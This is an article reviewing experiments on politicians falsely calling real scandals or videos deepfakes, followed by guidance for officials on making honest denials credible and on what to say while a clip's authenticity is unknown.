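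Researchers showed 15,287 American adults real scandals in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. Some people read about the remark and others watched it. Some then read a made-up reply in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake, while others saw no reply. One version of the reply stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days, and another blamed political opponents.

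The lie helped the politician against written reports. Across four of the five experiments, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations compared with silence, and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even supporters of the other party became less hostile. One experiment asked whether the politician had made the remark, and the lie reduced the share who thought so from 44% to 35% or 36%.

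False denials mostly failed when people had seen the politician make the remark on video. In February 2021, neither appealing to uncertainty nor blaming opponents helped the politician. In November 2022, appealing to uncertainty failed again, but blaming opponents raised support by 0.14. The researchers suggest that people may have heard more about deepfakes by then, or that the midterm elections may have made them more partisan.

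Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a much larger effect on video. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their speech, and asked them to imagine seeing it on social media with the claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. They rated the two politicians' leadership ability, on a scale from 1 to 7, at an average of 4.39 and 4.07 after the false claim and 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology, a gap of about one standard deviation.

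The comparison makes the lie look more effective than it was, because the apology confirmed a serious accusation. The study had no group that read neither statement, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the lie helping and how much from the apology hurting. Doubt about the clip seems to explain only a small part of the gap. In the study's analysis, people's belief that the video was fake accounted for 0.20 points of the 1.22-point average gap, about a sixth.

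The answers about manipulation are arguably more worrying. On a scale where 1 meant "not technically manipulated" and 4 meant "undecided", people who had just read an apology for the clip gave it 4.09 on average for one politician and 3.32 for the other. After the lie, the figures were 5.21 and 4.12. Many viewers apparently had little confidence in a real video even when the person in it admitted it was real, though the question itself may have made them suspicious.

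A false accusation of fakery can also make people doubt a genuine video of an official. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed 788 Dutch people a genuine video in which Frans Timmermans, then a senior EU official, argued for joint action on climate change. Some then read an invented fact-check that called the video a deepfake or, more mildly, said it contained inaccurate claims. Both versions made the video less credible, and the effect was still there three days later. In a pretest with 108 people, credibility was 4.37 out of 7 without a fact-check, 3.84 after the mild accusation and 3.78 after the deepfake accusation.

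The fact-check alleging a deepfake did as much damage as the milder one, even though people in the pretest rated it less credible (3.30 versus 4.04). Neither fact-check changed support for the climate policy itself.

| Experiment | What the liar called fake | Compared with | Did the lie pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and colleagues, four experiments | Written report | Silence | Yes, support rose 0.17 to 0.21 standard deviations |
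| Schiff and colleagues, October 2021 | Written report | Apology | Yes, support was 0.10 higher |
| Schiff and colleagues, February 2021 | Video | Silence | No |
| Schiff and colleagues, November 2022 | Video | Silence | Only when blaming opponents (0.14) |
| Grohmann and colleagues, early 2024 | Video | Apology | Yes, leadership ratings were about 1 standard deviation higher |
| Hameleers and Marquart | Video of somebody else | No accusation | Partly, the video lost credibility but its policy kept its support |

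All of this evidence dates from 2024 or earlier. Fake videos are now much better and far more common, so the claim that a real video is fake has probably become more believable, but showing this would take a new experiment.

Schiff and colleagues found that the lie didn't lower trust in the media compared with silence, although trust was higher when the politician apologized. Grohmann and colleagues found no effect on media trust, even compared with an apology. Neither team tested what happens when politicians make the claim repeatedly.

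### What makes a denial credible

If calling a real video a deepfake barely helps a lying official, calling a fake one a deepfake may not help an honest official either. Schiff and colleagues remark that there may be no "truth-teller's dividend".

A bare denial is weak evidence that a recording is fake, because people also deny real ones. Suppose a clip of a minister is equally likely to be real or fake, and ministers deny every fake clip and 80% of real ones. A denial then raises the probability that the clip is fake from 50% to only 56%. If ministers denied every real clip too, a denial wouldn't change the probability at all. Each official who lies about a recording therefore makes honest denials a little less useful.

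A denial is much more informative when it comes with evidence that a liar could rarely produce. Suppose 60% of innocent ministers can show that they were elsewhere, with confirmation from outsiders, and only 5% of guilty ones can fake this. The same clip would then have a 92% chance of being fake once the minister had produced such proof. These numbers are invented, but the example suggests that a denial should include at least one fact that would be hard to supply if the denial were false, and that people can check without trusting the official.

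The full original recording meets this standard when a forger has altered a genuine speech, especially if a broadcaster has its own copy. A cloned voice on a phone call may have no original to compare it with. A schedule works if the clip shows a particular time or place and somebody outside the office can confirm where the official was. A diary entry that only the official's staff have seen proves little. For a forged order, the office can point to the public register where every real order appears.

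Small physical details can also be persuasive. One of the fakes that Pawelczyk and colleagues used showed the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. Fact-checkers at the German news agency DPA noted that his facial tattoo had the wrong shape and that a chest tattoo, visible in public photographs since December 2023, was missing. Anyone can check this by comparing the pictures. Flaws like these may be harder to find in newer fakes, and a clip can be fake even if no one finds any.

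An outside forensic finding is most useful when the official can't control the result. The office should give the examiner the best copy available, let them publish their method and whatever they conclude, and pass on any uncertainty they report. A score from a detection website doesn't meet this standard because detectors make too many mistakes.

Blaming AI without evidence can also make the denial false. An official who calls a clip a deepfake is wrong if it turns out to be a real speech with a sentence cut out, even though the clip is misleading. The Dutch experiment suggests that officials gain nothing by using the stronger word, since the milder accusation was more believable and discredited the video just as much.

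In one of Schiff and colleagues' experiments, a politician's false claim of fakery produced a small gain in support (0.08 standard deviations), which practically disappeared among people who read a fact-check rejecting the claim. But their support did not fall below what it would have been if the politician had stayed silent. A politician who expected the same result would have little reason not to lie, so newsrooms shouldn't rely on politicians' fear of exposure and should check claims of fakery as carefully as they check the recordings.

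### While nobody knows

An official usually knows whether they accepted a bribe, but their press office may not. A clip may also come from a half-forgotten event years ago, or mix real and altered speech. If reporters are already calling, the office needs something to say before it has an answer. For example:

> Police Department: We have received questions about a video of the chief. We do not yet know whether it is genuine. The state crime laboratory is examining it, and we will publish its findings on Friday, whatever they are.

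This statement leaves out the accusation, so someone who hasn't seen the video learns only that it exists. It doesn't use the word "fake", which the department might have to withdraw, and it names an examiner who doesn't work for the chief. If the findings aren't ready on Friday, the department should say so that day. Until the video has spread widely, the department can limit the statement to people who ask.

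Meanwhile, staff should save the earliest copy they can find, because platforms compress videos and may remove evidence. They should also hold off on asking a platform to remove the clip as a fake, since removing a genuine recording would look like a cover-up.

Some facts don't depend on whether a clip is real. If a video shows a health official announcing that a clinic has closed, the clinic can confirm that it is open while others work out whether the official said so. If a call or message asks for money or passwords, the office can tell people not to respond, without waiting for anyone to examine the voice.

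If the recording turns out to be genuine, the office has to say that too. The experiments suggest the official may lose some support by admitting it. But residents who have seen the office confirm an embarrassing video have a reason to believe the office the next time it calls one fake.
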